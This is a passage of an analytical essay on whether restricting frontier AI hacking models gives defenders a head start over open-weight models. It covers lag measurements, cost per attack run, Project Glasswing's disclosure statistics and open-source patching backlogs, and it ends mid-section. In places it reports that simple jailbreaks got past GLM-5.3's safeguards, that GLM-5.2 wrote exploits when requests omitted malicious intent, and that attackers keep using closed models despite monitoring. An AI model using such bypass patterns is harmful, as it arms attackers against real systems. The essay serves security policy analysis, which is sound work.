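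Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. These cases show that some attackers use a closed model despite the monitoring, which counts against Saxe's view that they are unlikely to rely on one. But the report covers only attackers Anthropic caught on its own service, so it leaves out people who started with an open-weight model and whatever banned users tried next.

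Members of the Discord group made some effort to reach the most restricted model available, then used it for harmless tasks. Some of the demand for restricted models therefore comes from people who aren't trying to keep up with an opponent.

Figures on how many people use open-weight models would not show whether restrictions drive people to them, because price also attracts users. In Semgrep's August test, a run cost $4.29 with the open-weight GLM 5.2 and $22.23 with Claude Opus 5, so a security team that switched might have done so to save money. A better test would follow the same customers before and after a developer tightened its filters, as Anthropic did in June. Developers have some of those records, and platforms that resell many companies' models may have the rest.

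## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

An attacker who has no insider, false accounts or expert-built harness can wait, because some developer will eventually publish the weights of a model that can do what the restricted one did. How long this takes depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. That lag also sets a rough upper limit on the head start that restriction gives defenders.

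To measure the lag, a tester gives an open-weight model a set of tasks, finds the earliest closed model that did equally well, and counts the time between the two releases. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, so it was 4.3 months behind. On long simulated attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, which put it 6.7 months behind.

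The method is coarse because closed models are released at intervals. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days apart, so when open-weight models are compared with these two, just failing to match Opus 4.6 adds about 2.4 months to a model's measured lag. That accounts for the whole difference between 4.3 and 6.7 months.

### AISI's July study

Both comparisons come from AISI, which in July published its first estimate of the lag. Its 70 short tasks fall into four levels: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels, as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

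The long attack was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges and a stall is hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that open-weight models look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well than closed ones.

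AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months overall, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is probably real, but the 2026 figure is based on only two open-weight models. AISI also made no special effort to maximize their performance, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, using different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined ExploitBench, 285 capture-the-flag tasks and some older benchmarks into one score.

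Researchers can also estimate the gap without finding a closed model that matches the open-weight one. A study that 4o4-ai summarises rated models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take human professionals. The best models of early 2026 managed tasks of 3.2 hours. With ratings like these, researchers can fit a trend line to the closed models' results and find when it passed the open-weight model's level. The study put GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February, 5.7 months behind.

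#### What a run costs

Open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.)

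V4-Pro's low price helps an attacker who can tolerate failed runs, because the $85 that pays for one run with Opus 4.6 pays for 71 with V4-Pro. But retrying works only when failure is partly due to chance. If V4-Pro stalls because it lacks a skill that the next step requires, it will stall at that step on every run.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in points

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, a month after GLM-5.2. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the best American models on ExploitBench. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models.

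The result is less reassuring than it looks, because a gap in points does not show how many months behind a model is. In CAISI's own tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, although only ten weeks separated their releases. The difference shows how fast closed models had improved that spring. In July, nobody could measure how long defenders would have before an open-weight model made the same jump, because none had done so yet. AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict when one would.

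K3's lag also depends on what counts as catching up. K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview, announced 100 days before K3, had completed it in three of ten in AISI's first published results. If one completion is enough, K3 was just over three months behind. But K3 never took full control of a target on ExploitBench, so by that measure it had not caught up with the leading models.

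Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar split. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and K3 has since done the same. The best closed models were still clearly better at keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks.

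### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

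Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks implies a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do what Mythos Preview did, but less often or against easier targets. The index is the better guide to overall ability, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a cheaper competitor. But an attacker may need only one working exploit, so the date when a model can first write one matters more for attacks than its average score.

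In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) extended the comparison to three new ranges with stronger defences. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine; 23 steps | Finished 3 of 10 runs; step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10 runs; step 19 on average |
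| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no login; patched machines and one deliberately vulnerable website | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A network with no planted way in and no known weakness | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. It ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and the model refused nothing, so the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it.

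With so few runs, "comparable" is imprecise. A model that finishes 3 runs out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the test could miss a large difference in either direction. AISI acknowledges this and notes that it did not test other skills, such as writing exploits. That omission matters because exploit-writing was K3's weakest point and Moonshot had removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit that skill.

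Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, which makes the lag 137 days, or 4.5 months. This is near the low end of AISI's July estimate. It could be an underestimate, since the lag should be measured from the earliest closed model that does as well as K3.1 Pro. If Mythos Preview would have matched K3.1 Pro on these ranges, the lag would be 200 days, or 6.6 months.

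Faisal puts the cost of a successful K3.1 Pro run at around $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay on average about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced, which are still trivial sums for a criminal group.

#### The moving frontier

AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same while openly available models had become more capable. The danger from open models can therefore grow even if the lag doesn't change. In February 2026, with a lag of four months, the public had access to the hacking skill that closed models had in late 2025. By October, with a similar lag, the public had access to a model that could evade antivirus software and take over a small company network.

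Closed models had also improved. Six days before AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had built. According to Faisal, the Astra models solved it in every run they completed. Defenders with access to those models thus had capabilities that no open-weight model could match. AISI expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027.

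### Why the lag is not the same as a head start

In the CalRead example, the hospital installed the patch 100 days after the flaw was discovered. A lag of 131 days covers that period only if somebody uses the new model to look for flaws in CalRead within the first month, and only if attackers need the full 131 days to get the same ability. Several features of the measurement make the second condition uncertain.

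#### Hardware

Few people can run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre chips that CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone would take 40 H200s. Storing each parameter in one byte would reduce the number to 20 but might lower the model's quality.

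A state or a large criminal group can buy or rent that many. Anyone else can pay a company to host the model, as AISI did in its July study, but the company can keep records and close accounts. An attacker who wants to use a strong model unmonitored may therefore have to wait longer, until a smaller model catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That estimate covers general ability, and the delay for hacking could differ.

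So the lag is shortest for the attackers who already have the most alternatives. The poorly equipped attackers in Commey's analysis, who depend on what others make public, probably wait several months longer.

#### Benchmarks and real attacks

Nobody is watching for intruders on AISI's ranges, so if closed models are better than open-weight ones at avoiding detection, the lag is longer for real intrusions than on the ranges. A test with an alert defender might also show no lag, if both kinds of model failed equally.

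GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits evidently extends beyond benchmarks to real software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the model attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser. It worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published in its code but not yet sent to users. For roughly $1,000 per release, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

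Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, accepts that GLM-5.3 reached the level that had alarmed people about Mythos Preview, but points out that an attacker with an exploit still has to set up the page and bring people to it. Where these other steps take most of the time, getting a model that writes good exploits a few months earlier or later may make little difference.

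#### Safeguards

Testers usually switch off closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, as CAISI did for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The resulting lag is therefore measured against versions of the closed models that most people have never been able to use.

Members of the public without a jailbreak could not use Mythos 5's hacking ability in June, and still could not in December. They first got a comparable ability from K3.1 Pro. No lag can be calculated for them, because they still could not carry out attacks with any closed model of this strength. Approved defenders had Mythos 5 from 9 June, so 4.5 months is a fair measure of their advantage over people with only open-weight models.

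Open-weight models have safeguards too, but these depend heavily on how a user phrases a request. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose.

#### When the clock starts and stops

Measuring the gap from a model's release leaves out the time when only the developer has it. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* relays a warning that leading laboratories keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons, so published figures probably understate their lead. OpenAI, for example, held Astra back for several weeks.

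Whether this private period helps defenders depends on how the developer uses the model. If Anthropic searches open-source code with an unreleased model and reports what it finds, the maintainers' head start begins before the release date, but they gain nothing from the period if Anthropic uses the model only to write its own software.

The end of the period is also unclear, because Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service before it published the weights, eleven days before in K3's case. An attacker willing to use Moonshot's service could start on the first day, since K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks on that service. An attacker who feared that Moonshot was keeping records would wait for the weights. Moonshot, like any developer, had its own models before either date, which matters if the attacker is a government that can make demands of the company.

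### Does restriction itself lengthen the lag?

Limits on a closed model might slow the people who build open-weight models as well as the people who use them. The Decoder says K3 did poorly at exploits because distillation could not supply the hacking answers that had been blocked. If that is right, restriction also makes open-weight models lag further behind closed ones, but K3's scores alone cannot confirm that explanation.

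It would be more informative to compare the lag in hacking with the lag in skills that nobody restricts, before and after closed developers began blocking hacking requests. Suppose an open-weight model from before the blocks is four months behind on both hacking and mathematics, and one from after them is four months behind on mathematics but seven on hacking. A shortage of chips or money should have slowed both skills, so the extra three months would be evidence that the blocks had worked.

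Pieces of this comparison already exist. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, which puts it 4.3 months behind, but level only with GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, on overall ability, which puts it 6.1 months behind. GLM-5.2 came out a week after Anthropic introduced the blocks on Fable 5, too soon for them to have affected it much. Barry puts GLM-5.3, released two months later, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January at four months. The lag in hacking was smaller than the lag in general ability for GLM-5.2 but larger in the later figures, as the distillation idea predicts.

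This is suggestive at best, because the two organisations use different tests and Epoch AI's general figure dates from May, before GLM-5.3 existed. OpenAI had also been rerouting high-risk hacking requests to an older model since February, so some restrictions were already in place during the "before" period. Epoch AI could make a better comparison fairly easily, since it has an index for each kind of ability and could calculate both lags for the same series of open-weight models.

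K3.1 Pro's results count against a large effect. It matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges after 4.5 months, although Moonshot could not openly have asked Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, for help with hacking. But the ranges reward planning and persistence, which a developer can also train into a model using a closed model's answers to ordinary programming tasks. Blocked answers should weaken exploit-writing most clearly, and nobody has published an independent test of K3.1 Pro that would reveal such a weakness. A weakness there could also come from Moonshot's own filtering of the training data.

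The trend over time is also hard to interpret. The lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, then stayed roughly constant during the months when model restrictions were strictest. The restrictions may have stopped it from shrinking further. It is equally possible that it would have stopped shrinking anyway, or that Chinese developers were short of advanced chips, which the United States restricts separately.

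A closed developer could settle much of this by training two copies of a small model on answers from its own strongest model, leaving the hacking answers out of one copy's training, and comparing how well the two write exploits. The experiment requires unrestricted answers, which for models of this strength mainly Anthropic and OpenAI have.

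## Did approved defenders use their head start?

Large software companies with early access to Mythos Preview found and fixed many more flaws in their own products. The volunteers who maintain open-source code received thousands of reports and had fixed about one in eight by November. No public record shows who installed the patches, so it is unclear how far either effort protected users before open-weight models caught up.

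Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, provides the best evidence on the companies by comparing members of Project Glasswing with companies that could not join. Most publicly disclosed flaws get an entry in CVE, an international catalogue that lists the product, the date and often the finder. Mosk used these entries to count the flaws that 13 members (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

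The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies. Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could get access at any point. Mosk added Russian companies, which Anthropic also bars, but they disclosed only ten flaws in the period and did not change the result. A separate comparison with 26 large non-Chinese companies, such as Oracle and Intel, stops in May 2026 because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them.

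Suppose a member disclosed 20 flaws a month before April and 50 a month afterwards, while an outsider went from 4 to 5. The member's count grew 2.5-fold and the outsider's 1.25-fold. If the member's count would have grown at the outsider's rate without access to the model, then access doubled its disclosures. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate, and it is accurate only if that assumption about growth is correct.

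### What changed at the member companies

Access raised members' disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per company per month, relative to those of Chinese companies. This estimate weights companies roughly equally, and the increase was about 210% when Mosk gave more weight to companies that disclose more. Google's monthly disclosures, for example, rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September.

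Disclosures of high-impact flaws (those that would let an attacker do more damage than the median flaw) rose by about 150%, so the extra flaws were not mostly minor. Disclosures of memory-handling errors, which an AI tool can confirm by making the program crash, roughly doubled, as did disclosures of flaws such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm.

The extra flaws don't seem to have come from a backlog of old flaws that the companies already knew about, since those would have waited a long time for publication. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. The 22 days don't measure how quickly companies fixed flaws, because a company may reserve an identifier only once its fix is ready.

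Members also fixed flaws as quickly as before. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' finds to software vendors, records when it reports a flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has fixed it. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% relative to other vendors. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for flaws in members' software.

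Members fixed flaws as quickly after the launch as before it, but they had been fairly slow. Before the launch, they typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative had reported, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. These measures also leave out any flaw that a company had found but not yet fixed and disclosed, so a long backlog of such flaws would not appear in them.

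### How much of the rise came from Mythos?

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software companies as members, so their disclosures might have grown faster than those of Chinese companies anyway. Mosk found no sign of this in the months before members got the model, and no effect in a test that used an imaginary launch date a year earlier. When Mosk allowed members to have their own growth trend, their disclosures still roughly doubled.

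However, a steady trend would not capture any sudden effect of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and Chinese companies also could not use. When Mosk estimated the two models separately, disclosures rose by about 63% from access to Mythos Preview and by a further 57% in the period since Opus 4.6. These estimates do not fully separate the two models, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, but a good part of the 120% increase may come from having any recent Anthropic model.

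The comparison with large non-Chinese companies avoids this problem, since they could buy Opus 4.6 too. Members' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those companies', and the increase could be due to chance according to one of Mosk's two statistical tests. But this comparison covers only April and May, when the gap between members and Chinese companies was also much smaller than it later became.

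Mosk's comparison group also includes at least one company that had Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, is counted as an outsider, but Anthropic described it in May as a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs. Others among the 26 outsiders may also have had the model all along, because Anthropic gave it to more than 40 organisations in April without publishing a list. Such mistakes make the 40% too low. The true effect of Mythos Preview on these companies is therefore hard to estimate precisely, though it was probably well above zero.

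#### Chinese disclosure rules

In China, vendors must report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists or share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. These rules do not bias the comparison if they had the same effect before and after April. But if the authorities had quietly tightened them, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was.

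Mosk found no signs of such a change. Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month under their own identifiers after the launch, up from 46. Foreign researchers can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the vendor's help, so stricter rules should have raised the share of flaws published this way. That share barely changed, going from 63% to 61%. These figures can't rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

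Most of the 267 Chinese companies are tiny and disclose nothing in a typical month, so they are a poor match for Microsoft. When the comparison group included only the 27 best-known Chinese companies, the estimated increase was about 90%.

#### Publicity and outside researchers

Members' own security teams found about 4 flaws per company per month before they had access to the model and 32 afterwards. This eightfold rise is the best evidence that the model made a difference, but it accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54 per company per month, and most of the growth came from people who had no credited finds in 2024.

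Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so the model can't directly explain what they found. Publicity may explain some of their findings, because news that AI had found thousands of flaws in well-known American products could have drawn newcomers to search the same products with publicly available models. The comparison with Chinese products would remove this effect only if the newcomers had searched those products just as eagerly. Some of the outside reports also came from organisations, which could include other Glasswing members or Anthropic itself.

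#### Disclosures are not discoveries

The number of flaws a company publishes depends on what it chooses to disclose as well as what it finds. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in roughly a month, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, but Mosk's records show no Cloudflare disclosures in April or May. A company that runs its software on its own servers can repair a bug without telling anyone, because its customers have nothing to install.

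Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mosk measured an increase of about 470 disclosures a month across 13 companies, counting flaws of any severity. The two figures cover different organisations, and the partners rated severity themselves, but the difference is so large that most of what members found must have been unpublished at the time. Mosk therefore treats the estimate as a lower bound on the number of flaws found. The difference also means that members may have had thousands of known flaws still unfixed.

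### Did attackers use fewer of the flaws?

Mosk also counted how many of the disclosed flaws attackers had used, according to catalogues kept by CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the security company VulnCheck. The table gives the changes at member companies relative to each comparison group.

| Outcome | Relative to Chinese companies | Relative to large non-Chinese companies, to May |
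|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month of disclosure | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not statistically significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not statistically significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed (zero-days) | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number of flaws exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No significant change |

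The large falls in the share of flaws exploited are limited evidence that attackers were hindered, because the share also falls when companies disclose more flaws and the number exploited stays constant. Before the launch, member companies together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited about 6.5 (1.9%) within three months. If the companies disclose two-thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1%.

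The zero-day share is especially prone to this dilution. Companies often learn about a zero-day because someone has caught an attacker using it. Attackers usually have not discovered the flaws that a model finds by reading code, so adding hundreds of these flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

The results therefore support a fairly narrow claim, that the extra flaws were mostly ones attackers were not yet using and that disclosing them did not set off a visible wave of attacks within three months. The second finding matters because attackers can learn from each disclosure where to look. Only five of the flaws that members disclosed around the launch were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure. Still, the extra flaws were not obviously harmless. A standard scoring system rated them as likely to be exploited as earlier flaws, and the number of members' flaws with publicly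 available exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese companies, in line with the rise in disclosures.

If members had prevented attacks by finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days in their products should have fallen. It did not, but six months may be too short to show a decline. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Members' products also have only about four zero-days a month in total, which makes a decline hard to detect.

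Mosk's estimate for the three-month count of exploited flaws is also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The count measures flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers used against one embassy counts as much as one they used against a million home computers. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

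VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a similar calculation for flaws that Anthropic found. Attackers had exploited only two of 442, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the figure would be just as low if developers had fixed the flaws before any attacker noticed them.

### Outside researchers and excluded companies

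Many outside researchers earn a bounty for each valid flaw they report in a company's software. Glasswing gave its member companies a powerful tool for the same work. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, compared with what would be expected from other researchers' reports, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were no more likely to stop working.

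Outside reports to members still tripled because newcomers' reports more than made up for the drop in those from established researchers. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on members' code each found only about one fewer flaw every two years. Some of that decline may have happened anyway, because the number of flaws they found in members' code was already falling gradually in 2025.

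If established researchers did move because of Glasswing, companies without the model gained some of those researchers' attention. Restricted access would then have had an unplanned benefit for defenders outside the programme.

The excluded Chinese companies fell behind only in relative terms. Their combined disclosures rose from 157 flaws per month before the launch to 193 per month after it. Mosk compares Anthropic's ban to an export control because it makes the security of a country's software depend on whether its companies may use foreign models. The harm also extends beyond China. Many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers add to large networks of infected devices, so neglecting these flaws can harm people who don't own the products.

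### Reports that open-source maintainers could not absorb

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Any increase in patches for that software depends on its maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic published counts in May and November that allow a rough comparison of speeds.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
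|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled to almost 4,500. At three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch those, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

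In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers have to respond, some fixes are released without an announcement and so aren't counted, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day limit no longer explains much, because by 2 November every flaw reported before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, they would cover only about 40% of them. Some fixes may still be uncounted, but overload looks like the main cause.

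Anthropic had also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That early average could include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it left out the ones that took longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

#### Which fixes count?

VulnCheck reports a lower count of 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones between early September and early November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two tallies, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of reports, while the 629 includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch. On the broader measure, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an earlier VulnCheck post, gives 421 patched flaws in early September, so maintainers patched about 200 more in the next two months.

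VulnCheck also argues that delay wasted many of the finds. By September, developers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which supports this argument. The rise in duplicates listed in the ledger, from two in September to 1,670 in November, is weaker evidence. VulnCheck attributes it to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own finds, so the rise mostly reflects Claude reporting the same bug more than once.

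Outsiders can check few of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it about the rest. The ledger partly addresses this by storing a digital fingerprint of each report, so anyone can check the details against it once Anthropic publishes them. But most entries still show little more than the fingerprint.

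#### Checking takes people

Before a maintainer can repair a flaw, someone has to triage it, which means confirming that it is real, judging how serious it is and writing a usable report. Anthropic pays six security firms to do this, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic calls human review the slowest step, and some confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

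Skipping the review is faster. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, often at the maintainers' request. In October it opened *OSS Scanner*, a free service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. Anthropic intends it for projects that already keep up with their serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed.

When a service skips review, the maintainers have to do it. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from this service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many reports of all kinds were arriving. The maintainers therefore have no head start on those flaws, since attackers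 can read the reports as soon as they can.

Severity ratings don't help maintainers much in choosing what to fix first, because so many flaws are rated as urgent. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### Is a head start wasted without triage and distribution?

Suppose Anthropic or a partner found a flaw on 7 May, a month after Glasswing began. If the fix took 110 days, as was typical for outside reports to member companies, the patch would come out on 25 August. If a hospital then took fifty days to install it, as in the CalRead example, the hospital would be safe on 14 October, 190 days after the launch. *The Oracle's Gambit* calculates that the best period of exclusive access for this release is about 168 days, which would end before the hospital had installed the patch.

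The hospital would have been ten days ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 24 October, but up to two months behind GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could write complete exploits in August. If the flaw had been found in July, the hospital would have been behind both models. On these assumptions, the head start was just long enough for flaws found early, and any delay in checking or reporting them used it up.

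Patches can even leave users who are slow to install them worse off, because each fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. A head start that produces more patches therefore gives attackers more clues. Mosk's results suggest that attackers did not exploit many of these flaws within three months, but most of the flaws covered by those results became public before GLM-5.3 existed.

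There is also good evidence that defenders can make use of a head start. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox normally updates itself, so those fixes could reach most users quickly. Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic reported all these figures, but Mosk's independent data on how quickly vendors fix flaws support the same conclusion.

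These organisations have paid staff who know the code and can decide to release a fix. A company like Cloudflare also doesn't need to wait for anyone to install it. Volunteer maintainers don't have paid staff, and many can't be sure that the products containing their code will ever include a new version. The bottleneck therefore depends heavily on who owns the software, and a developer could consider this when choosing which defenders to admit first.

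Outside help can add some of the missing capacity. A project by the software company Red Hat had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). That is almost two-thirds as many patches as Anthropic had counted in total by November, although the two projects may overlap. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits buy more use of a model, which can draft patches but does not give volunteers more time to review them.

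Maintainers also don't need to fix every flaw to make users much safer, because attackers are known to have exploited only 1% to 2% of disclosed flaws. A programme that patches one flaw in eight could remove most of the danger or hardly any, depending on whether it patches the ones attackers would exploit. Nobody has shown how much danger Glasswing's open-source work has removed.

#### Gold Eagle

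The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, a clearinghouse meant to collect findings from government and industry, rank the flaws by urgency and coordinate repairs across critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists CISA, the Treasury and Defense departments, and unnamed open-source organisations and infrastructure operators as members, and Anthropic as an expected participant.

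A shared list could spare a maintainer five reports of the same flaw and show a water utility which of 600 updates to install this week. But Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts doubted from the start whether it could get flaws fixed as well as find them. The experts interviewed in August for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but agreed that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

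At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect the data. The lack of a stated plan for protecting the data is serious because an attacker who got a ranked list of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure could skip most of the work that Mythos Preview did for the defenders.

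## Do real attacks show that restriction slows offensive use?

Attackers used AI to break into government and company networks throughout 2026, and in the best-documented cases they used publicly available models. Restriction may have kept them from using stronger models, but they may not have needed stronger models, or investigators may have missed the attacks that used them.

### The missing comparison

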